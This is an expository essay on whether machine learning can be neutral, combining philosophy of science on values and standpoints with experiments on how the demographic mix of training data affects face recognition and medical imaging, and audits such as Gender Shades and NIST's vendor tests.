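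Johnson also challenges the distinction between scientific values, such as simplicity, and social ones. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 at the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simple theories that treat the male body as the standard. But researchers could have tested for a sex difference and still preferred simple theories, so the case may be better evidence that the trial was poor than that simplicity is a politically loaded value.

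In the December 2025 paper *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg argues that some of this reasoning is too quick. Data alone cannot determine which learning method to use, but that doesn't mean developers must rely on social values to choose one, since they often have purely scientific reasons for their choice. Sterkenburg still agrees that they cannot put those reasons into practice without also making some social value judgements.

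These arguments make a strong case that a system cannot act on its predictions without making value choices, but they do not show that it must favour a group. A court that sets its threshold at 90% makes a value choice, and it can still apply that threshold to everyone.

### Standpoints and organised criticism

If developers cannot avoid value choices, it matters who makes them. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, criticises the idea that scientists can see the world from no particular position, which she calls a "god trick". Human eyes, insect eyes and satellite cameras all pick up some things and miss others, and Haraway thinks the same is true of people who produce knowledge. She still wants faithful accounts of a real world, and does not conclude that all accounts are equally good. She thinks people who are open about their position can be held responsible for what they report.

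Standpoint theory adds that some social positions are better than others for noticing certain things. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. What people notice depends partly on their social position.
2. People whom a system harms have more reason to notice its faults than people whom it serves well.
3. Few developers belong to the groups that AI systems serve worst.
4. Teams would therefore notice more faults if they hired more people from those groups.

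Before the Gender Shades audit, for example, Joy Buolamwini found that she had to wear a white mask for face-detection software to register her in one of her own projects. A lighter-skinned developer could have used the same software for years without noticing the problem. Many standpoint theorists add that people gain such insight by reflecting together on their experiences, and that belonging to a group is not enough. *Why Standpoint Matters* also describes disputes about whether standpoint theory is a single theory.

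Helen Longino explains the value of diversity differently. Scientists need background assumptions to get from evidence to conclusions, and people who share an assumption may never notice it. Longino therefore treats objectivity as something a community achieves through criticism. The community needs places to publish objections, some shared standards, and roughly equal standing for qualified critics. It also has to change its views when the objections are good.

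Bueter, in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (2024), writes that standpoint theorists and followers of Longino agree that diversity is crucial but disagree about which kind matters and why. Suppose a face-recognition company has a team of light-skinned men. Standpoint theory predicts that hiring darker-skinned women would help the team find failures on faces like the new hires', but gives less reason to expect help with unrelated faults. Longino's view predicts that the new engineers would add little if they shared all their colleagues' assumptions, and that outside critics could help as much as new staff if the company had to answer them.

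Bueter wants diversity of both values and social position, but argues that it improves knowledge only if people get a fair hearing. A company that hires a diverse team but ignores its objections should therefore expect little benefit.

Neither view implies that a diverse team will be neutral. Standpoint theorists value certain people's perspectives because those perspectives are partial in a useful way, and Longino expects critics to have biases that other critics can correct. Standpoint theory also gives a reason not to rely on developers with no stake in the result, since they may be less likely to notice problems.

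### Neutral procedures, aims and effects

Neutrality might also mean impartiality between viewpoints. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a state could be neutral between its citizens' views about how to live:

- Neutrality of procedure: it follows rules that it can justify without relying on contested moral views, for instance by appealing to consistency.
- Neutrality of aim: it does nothing intended to favour one view over another.
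- Neutrality of effect: its actions do not help any view gain or lose followers.

Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Dai and Xiao give the example of schools, which inevitably influence which ideas flourish in a society. Rawls hoped instead for neutrality of aim, which a state can have even when its policies help some views more than others.

The same distinction explains how one person can call a rule neutral, another can call it biased against a group, and both can be right. The Toronto school boards applied their surname rule to everybody, and nothing suggests that they meant to disadvantage anyone. The rule was neutral in procedure and aim but not in effect, because it left many Chinese-Canadian pupils waiting for a teacher.

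Rawls's pessimism about effects doesn't apply to this case. He was writing about the popularity of whole worldviews over time, whereas the boards only had to spread a two-week delay fairly, which they could have done by assigning pupils at random.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a chatbot cannot be completely neutral between political views. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and refusing to answer can favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality relies on values such as tolerance. It is also hard to check whether a system is neutral, because nobody can be certain of a developer's intentions or foresee all the effects of an answer.

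Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought complete neutrality was out of reach but held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They therefore do not conclude that developers should stop trying to be neutral. A chatbot that explains the main arguments on both sides of a tax debate is closer to neutral than one that explains only one side, though it is still not perfectly neutral.

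### Should developers still aim for neutrality?

One reason to keep neutrality as an ideal is that it protects people from those who control an AI system. Developers who try not to favour their own political views leave users freer to form theirs, which matters because reasonable people disagree and the developers may be wrong. *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that Chinese chatbots censor information about Tiananmen Square in line with their government's position. Critics can object to this censorship because it favours one side, without first settling which political views are correct.

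Humphreys himself thinks that unbiased AI is a fantasy, and compares building AI to drawing a flat map of the globe, which always distorts something. On the Mercator map, Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is 14 times larger. Maps that show every country's area in the right proportion are much better for comparing sizes, although they distort shapes.

An unreachable standard can still help people choose between options if they say what they are measuring. Humphreys notes that the Dewey system for organising library books gives Christianity about 65 of the 100 sections on religion and Islam only one, although Christianity has about 2.3 billion followers and Islam about 2 billion. Librarians could make this split less lopsided without finding a perfectly neutral way to classify religions. Options are harder to rank when two standards conflict, as the fairness theorems show they can.

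One argument against the ideal is that it encourages people to hide their choices. If a company says that its hiring program simply follows the data, applicants may not think to ask who set the threshold or why. Rudner worried that scientists who refuse to think about their value judgements will make them haphazardly. He wanted them to pursue objectivity by stating precisely which value judgements they had made. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that value-free science would be a bad ideal even if scientists could achieve it. One of Douglas's reasons is that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes.

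Another objection is that neutrality can protect existing inequalities. An employer that applies the same rule to everyone may keep rejecting people who never had a fair chance to meet it. Treating opposing views equally can also mislead people when one side has much worse evidence.

Johnson argues that nobody can have a duty to make algorithms value-free, because they cannot be. Raz's point about degrees offers a reply when neutrality means impartiality, because a developer who cannot fully remove a group gap or a political slant can still have a duty to reduce it. The reply works less well when neutrality means freedom from value choices. A threshold of 90% is as much a value choice as one of 50%, so the developer can only explain the choice and let other people challenge it.

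### The objection to inclusion

Representative data is often presented as a benefit to the groups that were missing. The software developer Nabil Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, rejected this view the year before Gender Shades appeared. The argument can be put as follows:

1. The people who use facial recognition on a large scale will mostly be police and other powerful institutions that oppress Black people.
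2. If the technology gets better at recognising Black faces, these institutions will be able to watch and punish Black people more effectively.
3. Black people therefore have no reason to help make it more accurate on their faces.

Hassein cites Georgetown University research that found police face-recognition databases covered half of American adults, and notes that Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein would prefer to ban police from using such unreliable technology, and suggests that programmers work on ways to fool it.

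The argument against adding Black faces to facial recognition training data is strongest when the system's mistake is to miss someone, since that can protect a protester from the police. But a system can also match a face to the wrong person and lead the police to pursue an innocent person. Better data may reduce both kinds of mistake, so leaving Black faces out could protect some people from surveillance while exposing others to wrongful arrest. Banning police use of the technology would avoid this problem, but if the police will use it anyway, the case against better data is weaker.

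The argument also depends on what the system is for. Patients with darker skin usually benefit when a model gets better at spotting skin cancer on dark skin, because the doctor wants to treat the disease. Hassein's first premise is about police and state surveillance, so it would need separate support to apply in a hospital.

Hassein is just as sceptical of hiring more Black people in the technology industry, and argues that Black politicians and police officers have not ended the oppression of Black people. A standpoint theorist could accept much of this. A Black engineer may notice a fault that white colleagues miss, yet have no power to stop the company from selling the system to the police.

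## Training experiments that change the mix of groups in the data

Hassein's argument and the case for more inclusive data both assume that adding a group's examples to the training data makes a system more accurate on that group. Researchers can test this by training the same kind of model many times and changing only how many of the examples come from each group.

### How much data a group needs

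Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a model's error on a particular group, g:

error on g ≈ s × n_g^(−p) + t × n^(−q) + d

The formula has three terms:

- s × n_g^(−p) is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, s sets how large this part is, and p sets how fast it shrinks. If p is 1, doubling the group's examples halves it.
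- t × n^(−q) is the part that anybody's examples can reduce, where n is the total number of examples. A face-recognition model, for instance, can learn where eyes usually are from photographs of any group. The numbers t and q work like s and p.
- d is a floor that more data cannot lower. Some photographs may be too blurred for any model to recognise the person in them.

If s is zero for every group, the mix of groups doesn't affect accuracy. If t is zero, examples from one group don't affect accuracy for the others, as if each group had a separate model.

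Suppose t and d are zero, s is 10 and p is 1, so a group's error is 10 divided by its number of examples. A developer can afford 1,000 examples, and a minority makes up 10% of the population. The last column weights each group's error by its share of the population.

| Training data | Minority examples | Majority examples | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
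| Representative (10% minority) | 100 | 900 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Balanced (50% minority) | 500 | 500 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 25% minority | 250 | 750 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

When the minority is a tenth of the population, representative and balanced data give the same average error, and a mix between the two gives a lower one. With representative data, the model has already learned most of what the majority's examples can teach it, so one more minority example would reduce the average error about nine times as much as one more majority example. Once the minority makes up 25% of the data, an extra example from either group reduces the average error by the same amount, so changing the mix further cannot help.

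With the most accurate mix, the minority's error is still three times the majority's. Balanced data removes that gap but raises the average error from 0.016 to 0.020. The formula gives the size of this increase in this case, but the developer has to decide whether equal error is worth it.

Rolf and colleagues derive the best mix for any number of groups. If all groups have the same p, each group's best share is proportional to (its population share × s)^(1/(p+1)). In the example, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9, a ratio of one to three. When two groups differ only in size, the smaller group's best share always lies between its population share and one half.

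The best mix changes if one group is harder to learn. Balanced data would have the lowest average error if s were 90 for the minority and 10 for the majority, but representative data would if s were about 1.1 for the minority. So a developer cannot tell from the population figures alone which mix will have the lowest average error.

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets: pictures of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and census data. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. For the pictures of animals and vehicles, almost all the improvement on a group came from its own examples. For skin lesions, images of younger patients did little to improve results for patients aged 55 and over, but images of the older patients improved results for the younger ones.

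In all five datasets, the average error barely changed across the middle range of mixes, while the errors on individual groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often narrow a gap between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. The loss was larger when a group nearly disappeared from the data. In the skin-lesion dataset, the average error rose sharply once less than a fifth of the images came from patients aged 55 and over.

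Some developers give each example from a scarce group more weight in training without changing the data. Rolf and colleagues found that such methods helped most when a group was very scarce, but they helped less than a better mix of data did. On the book reviews, reweighting made the model worse.

The formula describes the general trend better than it predicts the best mix. Very different values of s, t, p and q fitted the results about equally well. Rolf and colleagues also tried using a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix of two genres for a training set of 40,000, aiming to minimize the error on whichever genre the model handled worse. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

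### Medical images

The clearest evidence in favour of balance comes from chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained a neural network to detect 14 diseases in a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. They varied the share of training images that came from women (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), kept the number of cases of each disease equal between the sexes, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

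They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained only on men's X-rays were consistently worse at diagnosing women than models trained only on women's, and that models trained only on women's X-rays were likewise worse at diagnosing men. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, its results were still significantly worse on average than with a model trained on balanced data. The researchers found the same tendency with two other kinds of network and in a second X-ray collection.

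Balancing the data did not detectably reduce performance. Models trained on half men and half women did about as well on women as models trained only on women, despite being trained on half as many images of women. In terms of Rolf's formula, images of women mattered a great deal up to a point, after which images of men were about as useful.

The experiment's results rule out a training set in which one sex is scarce, but they are less helpful for choosing between balanced and representative data. In the original collection, 43.5% of the images came from women, so a sample that matched it would have been nearly balanced.

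Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, ran a similar experiment on distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions. They used seven mixes of men and women, with five random versions of each, and tested every model on equal numbers of both sexes. Their standard model did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training data. It did about equally well on both sexes when the data was balanced, 75% female or 95% female, and did better on women only when the data contained no men.

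A 5% share of the training data was enough to prevent a gap for men, but women still faced one at 25%. Raumanns and colleagues did not run significance tests because they had so few runs, so the exact share at which the gap closes is uncertain.

They then varied age instead of sex. In one mix, 35% of the patients were 50 or younger and 5% were over 80; another reversed these shares, and a third gave five age bands equal shares. The youngest patients got the best results in every mix, even when they were the rarest group in the training data. Something other than the number of training examples must make lesions in older patients harder to classify. The experiment cannot show whether more data would overcome this difficulty or whether older groups have a higher minimum error rate.

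AI systems can also perform differently for men and women when the training data is balanced by sex. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study in which Klingenberg and colleagues trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans of equal numbers of men and women. The network was markedly better at detecting the disease in women.

### Men's and women's faces

Face-recognition programs decide whether two photographs show the same person, and they are usually less accurate for women than for men. Many people blame a shortage of women in the training data. To test this, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 models, one for each combination of two public collections of faces, seven subsets of each collection, and three loss functions, which are the formulas that training tries to minimise.

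Two of the seven subsets were the full collection, which was mostly male, and a balanced version made by removing men. The other five were smaller and all the same size, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the people. Albiero and colleagues tested each model on four sets of photographs. They set the threshold so that the model wrongly accepted only one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people, then measured how many pairs of the same person it accepted.

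Balancing the full collections did not equalise accuracy. It gave 24 comparisons between the sexes, and men's accuracy was higher in 22 of them. The most accurate combination of collection and loss function gave these results on mugshot-style photographs of white Americans when Albiero and colleagues trained it on the five smaller subsets:

| Women's share of training data | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy | Men's lead (points) |
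|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |

Adding photographs of women improved results for women, but most of the improvement came before women made up half of the training set. The gap between women and men was smallest on all four test sets when women made up 75% of the training set. According to the abstract, a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but the paper's tables and conclusion contradict this.

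The gap sometimes shrank mostly because men's results got worse. Between the 50% and 75% rows, this accounts for 0.65 points of the 0.77-point drop. On a harder test using web photographs of celebrities, the same change in the training data cut the gap from about 25 points to 14, but men's accuracy fell from 52% to 38%, and women's also fell, from 27% to 24%.

In other set-ups, balancing helped. With the simplest loss function and the smaller of the two collections, removing more than half a million photographs of men raised accuracy on African-American women from 70% to 85%, and even on African-American men from 91% to 95%. But with a more advanced loss function, removing the same photographs lowered accuracy on African-American women from 87% to 83%.

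The effect of balance therefore depends on how the developer trains the model. Some of the variation may also be chance, since Albiero and colleagues trained each set-up only once.

In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) looked for an explanation of the gap in the test photographs rather than in a shortage of women in the training data. Most of the men in the main test set had some facial hair. Two different people look less alike when one has a beard and the other is clean-shaven than when both are clean-shaven, so beards help a program tell men apart. Women's hair also tends to cover more of the face, which makes it harder to match two photographs of the same woman.

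Bhatta and colleagues removed photographs of people with beards or bald heads, then matched the remaining men and women on how much of the face their hair covered. The gap in accuracy between the sexes largely disappeared, both for ArcFace, a leading open program, and for a program trained on equal numbers of men and women.

The software used to detect facial hair was unreliable for African-American men. In a check of 100 clean-shaven men from this group, it classified only 32 correctly, so the comparison wrongly excluded many men. The finding also explains the gap without removing it for users, since cameras will still capture women with long hair.

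A review of this research, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), adds that a version of ArcFace trained on a newer collection of faces was more accurate overall but had the same differences between demographic groups.

### Racial mixes of faces

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues asked the same question about race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). They built 89 training sets from a collection that labels faces as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian, and varied the mix of these four categories. Each set contained 5,000 people, with 18 photographs of each. They then tested how often the models correctly identified whether two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each category.

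They measured racial bias by the variance of the four accuracy figures, which is the average squared distance from their mean. It is zero if a model is equally accurate on every group. These are some of their results with ArcFace:

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
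| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 40% African, 20% of each other group | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 9.4 |
| 40% Asian, 20% of each other group | 71.2% | 71.6% | 78.8% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 9.2 |
| 40% Indian, 20% of each other group | 71.1% | 71.8% | 79.7% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 11.3 |
| 40% Caucasian, 20% of each other group | 71.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 16.5 |

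Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the mix with 30% African faces, which had a much lower variance than balanced data and almost the same mean accuracy. That variance figure is unreliable, because a mix with 28% African faces and slightly more Indian ones had a variance of 12.2, and such a small change in the data is unlikely to have such a large effect by itself. The experiments show more convincingly that giving extra weight to any group except white people produced more even results than balanced data did.

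Training on 40% African faces and training on 40% Asian faces lowered the variance by similar amounts but affected the groups differently, so the variance alone does not show who benefited. With 40% African faces, accuracy on African faces rose by nearly three points over balanced data and hardly changed for the other groups. With 40% Asian faces, accuracy fell for every group, including Asians, and the results became more even mainly because it fell the most for white and Indian faces.

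Training on Asian faces generally did little to improve accuracy on Asian faces. ArcFace correctly judged 71.8% of Asian pairs when Gwilliam and colleagues trained it only on Asian faces, compared with 75.0% when they used only African faces and 76.4% when they used only white faces. This may be partly because Asian and Indian faces tended to fill more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs. A group's share of the training data may be a poor measure of how useful its examples are, because two groups can have the same number of photographs but differ in how well these match the conditions of use.

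Balancing the data had a more favourable result in programs that label faces as male or female. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined several public collections into a dataset called BalancedFace, designed to give equal shares to 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They trained the same network on BalancedFace and on two existing datasets, UTKFace and FairFace.

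The network correctly labelled 55% of Black women after training on UTKFace, 65% after FairFace and 72% after BalancedFace. Its accuracy on women varied by 19.5 points across racial groups with FairFace and by 8.9 points with BalancedFace. But its accuracy on Black men fell from 92.5% with UTKFace to 73.5% with BalancedFace, and its overall accuracy also fell slightly.

These datasets differ in their photographs and sources as well as their balance. Bahiru and colleagues also appear to have tested each model on photographs from its own dataset. The improvement for Black women is large, but the comparison cannot show how much of it came from balancing the groups.

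### When a group's share matters

By 2025, the results were hard to reconcile. Larrazabal and colleagues had found that models performed worse on women when the training data included too few of them, but other researchers had reported medical-imaging models whose performance on women stayed flat, or even fell, as the share of women rose. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to find out when balance helps.

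The researchers used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. For each, they trained a starting model on a random part of the data and then retrained only its last layer on new sets of examples. They divided the examples by one attribute at a time, such as sex, age, ethnicity or the angle of an X-ray. For every attribute, they built 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They averaged the results over nine runs.

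For each attribute, the researchers fitted a straight line to the accuracy figures and recorded its slope. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from 0 to 100% of the data. In the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. On the X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. On the skin lesions, the model was nearly 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source.

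Developers usually expect extra data to help a group most in one of three situations:

- The group was rare in the original training data.
- The original model performed badly on it.
- One answer is much more common than the other within the group, for instance because nearly all its members are healthy.

None of these consistently predicted which groups would benefit. Patients whose X-rays showed support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the original training data, but the model did not improve on them as their share rose. Some groups that started with the worst results also gained almost nothing.

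Alloula and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and its last layer computes the answer from that list. The hypothesis is that a group's share of the data matters when the network represents the group differently from other people with the same true answer. Under this hypothesis, what a network learns about sick men will also work for sick women if it represents them in the same way, but it needs examples of both if it represents them differently.

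Alloula and colleagues coloured images of digits red or green and trained a small network to classify each digit as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the network represented red and green digits in much the same way. Changing a colour's share of the training data hardly affected accuracy on that colour. But the task does require distinguishing between digits, and the network represented digits under 5 differently from those over 5. Accuracy on either of these groups dropped sharply as its share fell. The groups were alike in size, starting accuracy and balance of odd and even digits, so these three usual explanations could not account for the difference.

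Alloula and colleagues measured separation with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups have identical representations and 1 when their representations do not overlap. They also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. Suppose two groups have the same base rate, and the distance between them is at most ε among people with the same true answer. Any classifier that uses these representations then has an accuracy on each group within ε of its overall accuracy. The accuracies of two such classifiers trained on different mixes can therefore differ on one group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. With a distance of 0.02 and a difference in overall accuracy of one percentage point, the limit is five percentage points.

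This proves that the mix matters little when groups overlap closely, but not that it matters a lot when they are far apart. The evidence for that second part of the hypothesis is a correlation. In the three real-world datasets, the attributes with the greatest separation between groups also tended to have the steepest slopes. The correlation held when Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch, although its strength ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They also tried to make a network represent groups more similarly. The separation fell by about 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, which fits the hypothesis, but the change is too small to be strong evidence.

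Attributes of the image usually produced more separation than attributes of the patient. When Alloula and colleagues retrained two large models for reading chest X-rays, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by type of procedure or X-ray angle improved accuracy by two or three percentage points. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore help patients more by collecting X-rays from a missing angle than by equalising the number of men and women.

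Applying this to people requires caution. Alloula and colleagues divided ethnicity into white and non-white, so a small effect for this division could hide larger effects for particular groups. The distances are also hard to estimate from small samples, and the smallest group in the skin data had only 60 images. The researchers warn that others could misuse their findings to justify not collecting data on marginalised groups.

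The main experiments probably also understate how much the mix matters in an ordinary training run, because they changed only the last layer of a model that had already learned from a mixture of groups. When Alloula and colleagues trained more of the network, the effect of a group's share of the data on the model's error for that group was up to ten times as large. This may help explain why Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained their whole network on each mix, found a clear effect of sex.

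Balancing the groups in a set of tissue images is unlikely to stop a model from picking up on group membership, because the images themselves contain information about it. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict patients' sex, age group and race from 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 25 organs. When they balanced the groups during training, the average AUC fell only from 0.828 to 0.822 for sex, from 0.733 to 0.726 for age and from 0.662 to 0.644 for race. This does not show that a diagnostic model would use the information, or that it would serve any group worse.

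### Gaps at the decision threshold

Larrazabal and colleagues measured how well models ranked patients. A hospital also needs a threshold above which it treats an X-ray as positive, and error rates at that threshold can differ between groups even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group. Suppose a model gives every patient in one group a score 0.1 higher than it would give a similar patient in another. The ranking within each group, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. But more of the first group will score above the threshold, so the model will catch more of their disease and also give them more false alarms.

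Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 133 medical classifiers, using more than 700,000 images from ten public datasets. Each classifier combined an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, with a simple formula that converts those numbers into a score. For each classifier, they set one score threshold for all patients, chosen to catch 80% of positive cases in a validation sample.

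Their findings on race come mainly from 117 chest X-ray classifiers tested on patients from two American hospitals. The ranking did not differ significantly between racial groups in any classifier at either hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

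Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical classifier gave fewer false alarms on healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients than on those from white patients (13% versus 28%), but it also caught less of the disease in Hispanic patients (50% versus 70%).

Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 encoders of their own, some on X-rays in the hospital's natural racial mix and others on equal numbers from five racial categories. The typical racial gap in false positive rates was 8.9 percentage points with the natural mix, 9.6 with the balanced mix, and 9.3 with an encoder that had not learned from any images.

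This result is limited evidence against balancing because Lotfinia and colleagues balanced only the images that trained the encoders and left the data for the final classifiers unchanged. The balanced set was also much smaller, with about 28,000 images instead of 180,000. Balancing this early stage did not remove the gap, but the experiment did not test whether balancing the later stage would.

The quality of the rankings may have differed between groups even though the tests found no significant differences. At the first hospital, the typical difference in AUC between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, but only a difference of about 0.082 or more would have been significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. Lotfinia and colleagues did find significant differences in ranking between age groups within hospitals, in 64 of the 117 classifiers. Correcting these would require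 a better model, not just a different threshold.

The study does not explain why the scores differ between racial groups. One possibility is that some diseases are more common in some groups than in others, which can make error rates unequal even when scores are calibrated, as in the COMPAS dispute.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, although they did not test any method of changing thresholds. Separate thresholds would again mean different decisions for some patients with the same score. Face recognition has a similar difficulty. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, groups usually reach the same false match rate at different thresholds, but systems in use often apply one threshold to everybody.

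### From public datasets to commercial products

Most of these researchers trained their own models on public datasets. A company that sells face recognition may have far more photographs, a different loss function and its own way of setting thresholds. Albiero and colleagues found that changing the loss function alone could make balancing harmful instead of helpful, so the results of these experiments are not enough to predict what balancing would do for a particular product.

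Most of the experiments also kept the total amount of data fixed, so one group could gain examples only if another lost them. This design is right for isolating the effect of the mix, but companies can often collect more data without deleting any. In Rolf's formula, adding examples from one group never increases the error on another group. Some of the harm to men in the experiments on faces may therefore come from removing their photographs, and a company that only added photographs of women might avoid that harm.

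Gwilliam and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset grows. They began with 2,500 people per racial category and ten photographs of each person, then added 12,500 photographs from one category. In all but one comparison, accuracy rose more when the new photographs showed people already in the dataset than when they showed new people. Extra photographs of white people already in the dataset improved accuracy on African faces almost as much as on white faces. A company that counted only the people in each group would miss this effect.

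Inferring a product's faults from the make-up of its training data is equally risky. Raumanns and colleagues describe a study by Sies and colleagues of a skin-cancer program already approved for sale. Its training data contained more men than women, but Sies and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes when they tested it on a balanced set of patients. The large size of the training set may have made up for the imbalance.

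The conditions in which people use a system can matter much more than the mix of groups in its training data. Albiero and colleagues' best model, trained on equal numbers of men and women, accepted 99.95% of pairs of photographs of the same woman when the pictures came from a controlled university collection, but 27% when they were celebrity photographs from the web.

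## Audits of face and speech recognition systems in use

Companies that sell face recognition rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot retrain a product with a different mix of groups, but they can audit it. An auditor collects test examples with known answers, such as pairs of photographs that do or don't show the same person, and records which group each person belongs to. The auditor then runs the product on the examples and compares its error rates between groups.

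An audit can measure a gap in error rates between groups without access to the product's data or code, but it usually can't show what caused the gap. Suppose a program fails to match 5% of photographs of white men and 15% of photographs of Black women. The company may have trained it on too few photographs of Black women, but the women's photographs in the audit may also have been badly lit, or their hair may have covered more of their faces. The auditor would measure the same error rates whichever of these was the cause.

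### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades audit (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined IJB-A and Adience, two collections of photographs that researchers used as benchmarks for face analysis. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so mislabelling a third of them would lower a program's overall accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

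Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more even test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the same companies again in 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. The products had these error rates:

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
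|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had left out. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's system had an error rate of 31.4% and Kairos's had one of 22.5%. This suggests that the three companies in the first audit improved because it had embarrassed them, and not just because the whole industry was getting better, although five companies are too few to be sure.

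The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 analysis, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, attributes Microsoft's improvement to better-balanced data. Microsoft announced that it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so the two audits cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data.

People often cite Gender Shades as evidence about face recognition, but Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, point out that it tested gender classification, which is a different task. A gender classifier labels a single photograph, while a recognition program scores how similar two photographs are. A company's product could do badly at one task and well at the other.

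### How NIST tests face recognition

Grother and colleagues work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. For the 2019 report, they ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, including mugshots, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. In these tests, a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

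False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men. But a few developers submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference between groups in false positives.

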